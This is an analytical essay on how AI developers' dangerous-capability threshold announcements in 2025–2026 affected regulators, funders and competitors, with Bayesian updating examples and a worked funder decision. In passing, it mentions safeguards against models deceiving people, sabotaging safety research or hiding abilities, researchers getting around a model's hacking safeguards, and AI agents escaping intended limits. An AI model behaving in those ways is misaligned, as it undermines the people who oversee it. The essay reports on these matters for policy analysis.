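OpenAI faced an early test of SB 53 within days of its first High designation in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said the framework required special safeguards to stop a model at the High level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

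OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that the model did not demonstrate such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

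The two sides disagree about both the rule and the model. Even if OpenAI was right about the rule, it assessed the model with substitute tests and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI had also applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it withheld the extra safeguards because the model had not demonstrated autonomy. It might have decided differently if it had asked whether it could rule out autonomy. The law doesn't obviously require the same standard for both, since each developer writes its own framework. But the inconsistency is a good reason for outsiders to check which safeguards a developer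 applied, as well as whether it rated the model High.

The complaint would have been easier to settle if OpenAI had amended the framework before the release, as the Midas Project said it should have, because readers could then have compared the old and new versions. OpenAI instead explained its intention in the system card for the model in question, so readers had to decide whether the explanation clarified the rule or loosened it.

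OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint therefore showed that OpenAI's promise was open to dispute, but not that OpenAI had broken the law. The office's refusal to comment is also weak evidence of compliance, because it would have given the same answer whether or not it was investigating.

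## What outside organizations have done in response

Anthropic hoped its framework would lead to laws such as SB 53. It also hoped that when one of its models reached an important threshold, it would adopt the matching safeguards, show its evidence to other developers and governments, and press them to act too. It expected to need their help because it thought some of the later safeguards, such as stopping states from misusing a model, would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve.

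### Anthropic's verdict

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its thresholds had not created this consensus, "although there was some of this effect". It gave two main reasons. The company was often unsure whether its own models had passed a threshold (the "zone of ambiguity"), which weakened its case to others. Politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had gained little traction in the US federal government. Anthropic no longer expected governments to act simply because models crossed thresholds.

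Clear evidence of a dangerous ability should have brought action if ambiguity was the main obstacle, but it might have achieved little if the main obstacle was politics. The 2025 biology designations don't show which was the main obstacle, because the evidence was ambiguous and the politics unfavourable at the same time.

Anthropic claimed some successes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and some companies later built classifiers like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. But the frameworks spread before Anthropic had announced that any model needed ASL-3, so their spread is evidence that publishing a policy can influence competitors, and it provides little evidence about the effect of announcing that a model has crossed a threshold.

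### After the 2025 biology designations

The designations certainly caused press coverage, since the stories were about them. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* opened with the possibility that the newest models could help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic. Further down, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that the company was not claiming to know that Claude Opus 4 was risky, only that "we can't rule it out". NBC DFW, a Texas television station, put the same caveat at the top of its story. Two months later, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) used "raises" in its headline but "might raise" in its first sentence.

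Some specialist writers questioned the announcement itself. Ho and Berg (2025) responded to the ASL-3 activation by asking, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, whether developers' tests capture the danger they are meant to measure. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4 when it released the model.

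The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a more favorable assessment of ChatGPT agent. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for applying the High label without definitive evidence and recommended its approach to other developers. OpenAI had concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions, so it looked for patterns of use as well as single dangerous requests. It sorted biological content into red (blocked at once), yellow (general answers only) and green (usually fine to share).

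Teran left open how well the colour system would resist jailbreaks, who would qualify for the programme that gives trusted researchers more access, and how quickly OpenAI could catch somebody exploiting the system. These are good questions, but the assessment relies on OpenAI's description of its safeguards and doesn't test them. The designation clearly caused NTI to comment, but Teran doesn't mention any change in NTI's own programmes, which would have been a much larger response.

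Other developers changed their practices. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment whose advisers come from 30 countries, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened their safeguards within a few months because they could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. The 2026 edition repeated the finding in its highlights, according to the Australian news agency AAP.

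The other two companies were not necessarily following Anthropic. OpenAI had committed itself to safeguards at its High threshold in April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3, and would probably have acted on its own test results in any case. Kaplan had hoped Anthropic would influence others more subtly, by showing that a company could restrain itself without losing money and so making it easier for them to do the same. That may have happened, but the order of events can't confirm it.

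The strongest evidence that these announcements affected policy comes from California. After vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), that June. The group concluded that evidence of risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had grown between the two versions. The article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* says the final version cited worrying jumps in ability that the leading companies had themselves reported. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations.

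Developers' disclosures did reach the people shaping a law. They probably didn't decide the outcome, because Newsom had asked for the advice months before either designation, and the same analysis calls SB 53 much narrower than the bill he had vetoed. Disclosures that weren't designations also mattered. The *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* remarks on growing risk and then mentions OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 models that came before OpenAI's first High designation in biology.

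There seems to be no prominent case of a foundation publicly attributing a change in its grants to either designation. That is weak evidence that none changed course, since a foundation can change its grants without explaining why. If one did fund more work on biological defences in late 2025, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was responding to ASL-3, the test results behind it, or years of earlier argument about the same danger.

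### The June executive order

The US government became much more active two months after Anthropic's verdict. President Trump had rescinded an order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government when he returned to office in January 2025. By early May 2026, his administration was reportedly building something similar and arguably more intrusive (Loesel, 2026). Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the administration shelved a draft order in late May and that Trump signed a nearly identical one on 2 June.

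The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Developers and the government can also choose together which partners get early access. The order says that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

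The executive order was most likely a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. The order names no company or model, but King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* notes that it followed increased attention to such abilities, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that Mythos triggered it. The timing also fits, since Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked with the government on the approach for ten weeks. That puts the start around 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

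Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview probably influenced the government, but none of them was a formal designation, because Anthropic's framework has no cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI had formally designated a model High in cybersecurity in February, and the government did not respond comparably. This is some evidence that ambiguity had been a bigger obstacle to government action than politics, because the administration still put competitiveness first but acted once the danger was easier to demonstrate. Hacking may be a special case, though, because much of the order concerns defending the government's own computers, and officials need less persuading to do that than to regulate an industry.

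### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards against use in hacking. At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer's access to both models.

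Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter did not specify the security concern. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), gives the fullest account. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says at least eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

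Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got the models back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaching people who are not supposed to have it.

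The immediate cause of the withdrawal was probably the Amazon report. Officials told Anthropic they had acted after learning of a way around the safeguards, and they relented once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in portraying the problem as small, but the government's brief public explanation is consistent with Anthropic's account. A formal cybersecurity designation cannot have caused the withdrawal, because Anthropic had not made one.

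The report does not explain why the response was so severe if much weaker models could do the same thing. Officials may have worried less about what the researchers had extracted than about what else the safeguards were blocking. A small flaw in Fable's safeguards could matter more than a large one in a weaker model's, because a more skilled attacker might exploit it further and reach the full abilities of Mythos.

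The order may instead have been politically motivated. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw it as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or simply being extreme about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for describing its product as a weapon, since "eventually a government takes you at your word".

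Girnus comes closest to saying that an announcement caused the withdrawal. If he is right, the cause was the general message that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, which a company can send with or without a threshold.

The order made other companies think about their own exposure. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

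### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic explains everything. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

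OpenAI complied and launched the model on 26 June to about 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government cleared a wider release on 8 July. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

This time OpenAI had a formal finding to report. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company was treating all three versions as High in cybersecurity and that none reached Critical. Sol, the strongest, had found flaws in Chrome and Firefox and worked out pieces of an attack, but had not produced a complete one on its own. Officials had previewed the model's abilities for themselves. OpenAI's levels would have given them no new reason to step in, since the company had been releasing High models since February. OpenAI's own results also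 support the comparison with Mythos, because Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while producing a third as much text.

Ability does not explain the whole pattern either, as the other models of 2026 show.

| Model | Developer's cybersecurity level | US government's response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | High | No request to limit the launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | None | Work on what became the June order |
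| GPT-5.5, spring | No higher than High | No export controls |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | None | Export controls for 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June | High | Request for a limited launch |

GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on the British government's hacking tests, but the US government took no action against it. OpenAI had released it before the June order and without the alarm that surrounded Mythos. Timing and publicity therefore seem to have influenced the US government's response, along with the models' abilities.

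The threat of export controls may also have made OpenAI more willing to agree. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks so, and regards the system as voluntary in name only. However, Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI could have already been cooperating and then found it harder to refuse.

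*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also called the result involuntary licensing. In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the way officials were making these decisions an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed the administration for having dismissed the risks and hired no experts in advance.

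The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. When OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical a month later, outsiders could not tell whether the label influenced officials. Britain was more open about its reasons. Its National Cyber Security Centre linked its public advice to the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra and Astra's successor.

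### Published strategy triggers

Few organizations, if any, seem to have published a rule for what they will do when a named developer declares that a model has crossed a named threshold. Some may have private plans, but then developers can't know in advance what their announcements will set off, and outsiders can't check later whether the organization followed its plan.

The June order is the nearest equivalent. It directs officials to decide how capable a model must be to qualify as a covered frontier model, and it lists what may happen once a model qualifies. But the government sets this threshold itself, and the threshold is classified and covers only hacking. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the benchmark as groundwork for a compulsory system, because the government could measure for itself when a model had become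 dangerous. Such a system would depend much less on what developers announce.

Anthropic's promises to the government after the Fable dispute don't refer to its own thresholds either. It will give officials early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and a model below every threshold in its framework could fit that description.

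It also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, because governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one. The scale would be based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is right, the technique would score low on at least the first criterion. With such a scale, officials might have responded more mildly in June, but only if they had accepted Anthropic's scoring.

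SB 53's published triggers depend on a developer's revenue and computing power. Bommasani and colleagues had advised lawmakers to match thresholds to each rule's purpose and to keep the power to replace them. Revenue and computing power are easier to verify than a claim about biological weapons, and a company can't avoid the triggers by not announcing that it crossed a safety threshold.

Other groups have called for action in response to incidents. After AI agents escaped their intended limits in 2026, LawAI, a legal research group, argued that voluntary reports from companies were insufficient and that governments needed compulsory incident reporting, with the power to investigate. An incident shares some weaknesses with a designation, since the developer often learns of it first and may describe it favourably. But whether something happened is usually harder to dispute than whether a model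 could do it.

Some of the most explicit published rules for responding to another organization's model are in the developers' own frameworks. For example, OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, in response to a less careful competitor. Anthropic had hoped that when one company crossed a threshold, others would become more careful, but this rule allows OpenAI to become less careful.

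## How far an announcement should change an outsider's estimates and plans

Few organizations have decided in advance what to do when a developer announces that a threshold was crossed, so most have to interpret each announcement as it arrives. An announcement may be evidence about whether a dangerous capability exists, how soon much more general AI will arrive, or whether the developer keeps to its own rules. It can be strong evidence on one of these questions and almost no evidence on another.

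### What a biology designation leaves open

A funder who reads that a chatbot might help a novice make a weapon has little reason to conclude from this that AI as a whole is advancing faster than expected. A model gets close to a biology threshold by knowing a lot of virology and explaining it well, and neither skill does much to help a company build its next model.

General AI, which can do most intellectual work without people, will arrive much sooner if AI can speed up AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating that research compresses many years of progress into months. Cotra therefore considers METR's finding about Anthropic's pace the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, well ahead of the attack on Hugging Face. If faster research produces better models, and better models speed up research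 again, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz puts the pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Cotra and Mowshowitz both call the extrapolation naive, because the estimates could be wrong or some bottleneck could stop the gains from compounding.

A model can also be alarming without being more capable than forecast. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Mythos 5 three days after it went on sale. Before the release, METR (2026) had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. The withdrawal therefore gave forecasters who already assumed that trend no reason to expect advances sooner.

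### Anthropic's declaration of 10 November

In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the company's research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended its share prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

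Anthropic declared an expected crossing, which its July wording allows, rather than a demonstrated crossing or a precautionary designation. The declaration gives no new information about what any existing model can do. It is more informative about how soon general AI may arrive, but Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic also kept its forecasts for future models, among other material, out of METR's public assessment.

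The declaration reflects fairly well on how Anthropic treats its own rules. Anthropic made it before selling any shares, so the offering did not keep the company quiet for long, although the legal risk of leaving something out of a prospectus may have prompted the disclosure more than the safety policy did. Anthropic's next steps will be more revealing. Its policy describes a state called "eyes on everything", in which the company would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats from insiders, including AI systems. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

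In February, Anthropic adopted more flexible responses in place of what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes as a binary trigger, so outsiders now have less to hold the company to. Williams and Freund point out that the change did not lower any existing protections, and that Anthropic promised to match competitors' protections that work better and cost about the same.

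### Updating by likelihood ratio

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a statement should change their estimate. They start with the odds that a model has the capability, meaning the probability that it does divided by the probability that it does not. They then multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing the statement if the model has the capability divided by the chance of hearing it if the model does not. The examples that follow use invented probabilities.

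Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that the developer would make a precautionary designation 95% of the time if the model had the capability and 50% of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9. After the designation, the odds are 0.25 × 1.9, or 0.475, and the probability is 0.475 ÷ 1.475, or about 32%.

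A statement that the model meets the threshold is harder to make by mistake. Suppose the developer would make it 60% of the time when the capability is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. The statement is then 12 times as likely when the capability is present, so an initial estimate of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) rises to 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

An outsider should also update its estimate when a developer announces nothing. Suppose the outsider starts with a 40% estimate that the capability is present, and the developer would say nothing 60% of the time if it were present and 98% of the time if it were absent. Silence is then 0.61 times as likely with the capability as without it, so the estimate falls to 29%.

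The table repeats these three cases and changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Statement | Starting estimate | Chance if present | Chance if absent | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary designation | 20% | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 32% |
| Same, from a developer that designates nearly every model | 20% | 98% | 90% | 1.1 | 21% |
| Same, from a developer that designates sparingly | 20% | 95% | 20% | 4.8 | 54% |
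| "Meets the threshold" | 20% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| Same, from a developer slower to say so | 20% | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| Same, with fewer false alarms | 20% | 60% | 1% | 60 | 94% |
| Same, heard by a more skeptical outsider | 5% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 39% |
| Silence | 40% | 60% | 98% | 0.61 | 29% |
| Silence from a developer that nearly always declares | 40% | 10% | 98% | 0.10 | 6% |
| Silence from a developer that rarely declares | 40% | 90% | 98% | 0.92 | 38% |

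For both kinds of announcement, the chance of a false alarm matters most. A developer will almost certainly make a precautionary designation when the capability is present, so the designation's value as evidence depends almost entirely on how often the developer makes one when the capability is absent. Outsiders can estimate this roughly by counting the models the developer has tested and cleared. For a "meets" statement, the published evidence is more helpful. Working exploits like those of GPT-6 Astra make a false alarm unlikely, while an unexplained change of wording from "treat" to "judge" does little to rule one out.

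How much an outsider can infer from a developer's silence depends on how often the developer would stay quiet about a capability that was there. It might stay quiet because a declaration would have consequences it wants to avoid, or because it does not know. Zinner reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. That puts its silence about the pace of research closer to the last row of the table than to the row above it. Even so, in mid-July most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

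By the same arithmetic, a biology designation should barely change a forecast of general AI. Suppose an outsider gives a 30% chance to general AI within five years. If it is coming that soon, a biology designation by mid-2025 was perhaps 90% likely. If it is not, the designation was still perhaps 80% likely, because models were getting better at biology either way. The first likelihood is only about 1.1 times the second, so the outsider's estimate should rise from 30% to about 33%.

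When a developer first treats a model as crossing a threshold and later judges that it has, as OpenAI did with Astra, it would be wrong to multiply 1.9 by 12. If every model judged to have crossed was first treated as crossing, the stronger statement already includes the weaker one. Only the 12 then applies, and the estimate should end at 75%, not at the 85% that multiplying gives.

A precautionary designation that never becomes a finding can even be mild evidence against the capability. On the invented figures, a developer stops at the precautionary stage 35% of the time if the capability is present (95 − 60) and 45% of the time if it is absent (50 − 5), which would lower the outsider's estimate from 20% to 16%. This inference holds only if the developer has had the means and time to run tests that could settle the question. OpenAI needed less than four weeks to do so for Astra. In biology,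 where such a trial takes many months and may still be inconclusive, the lack of a stronger statement is very little evidence against the capability.

### Announcements that were already expected

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. Its o3 model was still below that level. OpenAI gave no exact date, but its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some of o3's successors to reach it, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High.

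An outsider who believed the forecast should have changed their estimate in June and had little left to change in July. There is an exact limit on how much. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates one might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is, because otherwise one should change it today. Suppose that after the June notice an outsider gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's next model could help novices make a weapon, and a 90% chance that OpenAI would designate it High. Let *x* be the estimate after a designation and *y* the estimate after none:

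0.9 × *x* + 0.1 × *y* = 0.30

Since *y* cannot be below zero, *x* cannot be above 0.30 ÷ 0.9, or 33%. If the outsider had thought a designation only 50% likely, the limit would have been 60%. When people are nearly sure that an announcement is coming, its failure to arrive would be more informative than its arrival.

OpenAI has issued such warnings repeatedly. In December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives the scores behind this. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI designated GPT-5.3-Codex High the following February. When it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, OpenAI cited its June 2025 notice as a precedent for speaking early.

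How much a reader learns from an announcement also depends on what that reader already expected. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecasts after METR's November assessment because he had already made the major ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, so he had much more to revise after the same assessment. Even people who never saw Anthropic's internal data had some warning, because on 12 September the company's chief executive had called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

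A small change in an estimate can still justify a large change of plan if it moves the estimate past the point where action becomes worthwhile. Having expected an announcement is a reason to change the estimate less, but not a reason to treat the danger as less important.

### Announcements that share a source

Suppose three developers each make a precautionary biology designation, and an outsider wants to know whether models of that generation can help novices make weapons. If the three designations were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, the outsider could multiply the ratios to get about 6.9, which would raise a 20% estimate to 63%. If all three developers had relied on one test and always reached the same verdict, the first designation would raise the estimate to 32%, and the second and third would add nothing.

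Verdicts usually fall somewhere between fully independent and fully copied. Suppose they are equally likely to be independent or copies of one another. If the capability is present, the chance of three designations is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95³, or about 90%. If it is absent, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5³, or about 31%. The ratio of the two is 2.9, which raises the estimate to 42%, closer to the figure for a single designation than to the figure for three independent ones. The possibility of copying lowers the estimate this much because one shared false alarm is far more likely than three separate ones.

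Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all drew on SecureBio for testing in 2025, so an outsider should treat their three biology warnings as little more evidence than a single warning. Shared assumptions also make the warnings less independent. If all three developers underrated how much hands-on skill laboratory work requires, they would all have been too worried, even if their test questions differed.

Both discounts apply to Anthropic's 10 November declaration. The company had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and the declaration drew on much the same internal evidence that METR had assessed five days earlier. Readers who had already taken METR's findings into account should have changed their estimates only a little more.

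### A rule written in advance

An organization that waits for an announcement before deciding how to respond will be choosing under pressure, amid news coverage. A rule written beforehand can be short, but it has to describe the worrying ability itself instead of naming a level such as ASL-4, which Anthropic abolished. In its latest declaration, Anthropic said that its expected progress met the research threshold, not that any model did, so a funder waiting for it to designate a model as crossing that threshold would still be waiting. If the funder's rule had instead referred to a leading developer improving its models twice as fast as before, largely because of AI, the funder would have known that the rule applied.

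The rule should also match each kind of statement to a response. A precautionary designation justifies steps that are cheap and easy to undo, such as asking grantees what they could do with more money, commissioning a plan or making a small one-year grant. The same reasoning leads a developer to add safeguards to a model that is probably harmless. A statement that a crossing is expected can justify somewhat more, depending on how much of the forecast outsiders can see. An organization should wait for evidence from outside the developer before closing a programme, dismissing specialists or spending down an endowment, even when the developer says it has demonstrated the capability.

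Outside evidence is strongest when another organization makes its own measurements, as the AI Security Institute did with Astra. It is weaker when an evaluator interprets the developer's data, and weakest when the evaluator comments only on the developer's written argument. Even such comments can be valuable, as when METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

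Every change the rule triggers needs a review date, preferably just after new evidence is due. Without one, a temporary grant tends to become permanent, and an organization waiting for more evidence can wait indefinitely.

The rule also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on developers' announcements. METR's "time horizon" measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that this length was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. A funder that had planned a review if growth passed fivefold a year would have started it months before Anthropic declared in November that it had met its research threshold. The post also predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, which is a good reason for the trigger to start a review rather than an automatic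 transfer of money.

Public measurements also have gaps. METR could not set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. The rule should therefore also trigger a review when a test can no longer measure a model's abilities. No public benchmark covers models that developers keep for their own staff, so outsiders still depend on the companies' internal assessments for the models that may matter most.

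### A funder's choice

A hypothetical foundation gives $20 million a year to work on AI risk. It spends $14 million on long-term research, including fellowships for doctoral students, and $6 million on urgent work, such as testing the safeguards on current models. It wants to know when to move money from research to urgent work, which depends mainly on whether general AI will arrive within about five years, before much of the research can produce useful results.

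The foundation's staff estimate what each $1 million would achieve, in arbitrary units. These figures are invented too.

| Use of $1 million | If general AI arrives early | If it arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term research | 2 | 10 |
| Urgent work | 12 | 4 |

Moving $1 million from research to urgent work gains 10 units if general AI arrives early and loses 6 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the move is worthwhile when 10 × *p* is more than 6 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* exceeds 37.5%. Closing the fellowship programme would lose a further 2 units per $1 million in either case, because the foundation could not easily get back the students and staff it lost. The result would then be a gain of 8 or a loss of 8, so closing the programme is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 50%.

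The foundation starts with an estimate of 30% and does not change its budget. The biology designations of 2025 raise the estimate to 33%, which is still too low to justify a change. The designations may be a reason to spend some of the urgent money on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but not to take money from long-term research.

In November 2026, the foundation reads METR's assessment of Anthropic. It judges that such a finding would be three times as likely if general AI were coming early as if it were not, so it raises its estimate from 30% to 56%. Then it learns of Anthropic's declaration. On its own, the declaration might have had a likelihood ratio of 2 and raised the estimate from 30% to 46%. But METR's assessment already contained most of the same information, so the foundation uses a ratio of 1.2 and ends at 61%. If it had used 2, it would have counted some of the evidence twice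 and reached 72%.

An estimate of 61% is high enough for either move. But the outside evidence is only partly independent, because METR worked from Anthropic's data. METR also got a speed-up of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The foundation therefore moves $3 million in uncommitted funds into one-year grants for urgent work. It stops making new five-year commitments but keeps the fellowships open. It sets a review for the end of February 2027, by which time Anthropic should have published its next risk report. If an evaluator has found a similar acceleration at a second developer by then, the foundation will close the fellowships to new students.

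The result depends as much on how highly the foundation values urgent work as on its forecast. If urgent work were worth only 8 units in the early case, perhaps because good projects are scarce, moving uncommitted money would be worthwhile only above 50%, and closing the fellowships only above 67%. At 61%, the foundation would still move the uncommitted money, but it would have no reason to prepare to close the fellowships.

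### When waiting costs too much

A critic of this rule could say that corroboration arrives too late to be useful. The results of the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models came out six months after it ended, and METR's review of Anthropic's February report appeared when a stronger model already existed. Evidence about the pace of research necessarily lags because, as Zinner points out, the research behind a faster trend has already happened by the time benchmarks show it. If Cotra's simple extrapolation were right, a funder that waited three months for corroboration would have used up a quarter of the time available.

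The foundation's figures show when the objection is correct. If it puts the chance of general AI coming early at 60%, closing the fellowships at once is worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 8, or 1.6 units per $1 million. Or it can wait three months for a second assessment and close them only if that assessment confirms the acceleration. Suppose the assessment would confirm it 72% of the time if general AI is coming early and 40% if it is not.

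If early arrival means four years from now, a three-month delay loses a sixteenth of the 8-unit gain, which leaves 7.5. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.72 × 7.5 − 0.4 × 0.40 × 8, or about 2.0 units, which is better than acting at once. If early arrival means one year from now, the delay loses a quarter of the gain, which leaves 6. Waiting is then worth about 1.3 units, and the foundation does better by acting at once. The two choices are equally good if early arrival means 18 months from now.

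The case for waiting is much stronger at a lower estimate. If the foundation had heard only Anthropic's declaration and its estimate were 46%, closing the fellowships at once would have lost 0.6 units on average, while waiting would still have gained about 0.3, even with general AI only a year away. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who are already fairly convinced and expect general AI very soon, and they should act on the evidence they have. Everyone else can avoid much of the loss from waiting by taking reversible steps early, because the urgent grants start at once and only the fellowship decision is delayed.

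The foundation should also limit how long it waits for an outside assessment. Evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models and internal data, so a funder that refused to act until an outsider had confirmed the danger would let a developer delay the funder's plans by refusing access. If no outside assessment has appeared by the review date, the foundation should decide on the evidence it has and treat any refusal of access as a reason for more concern.
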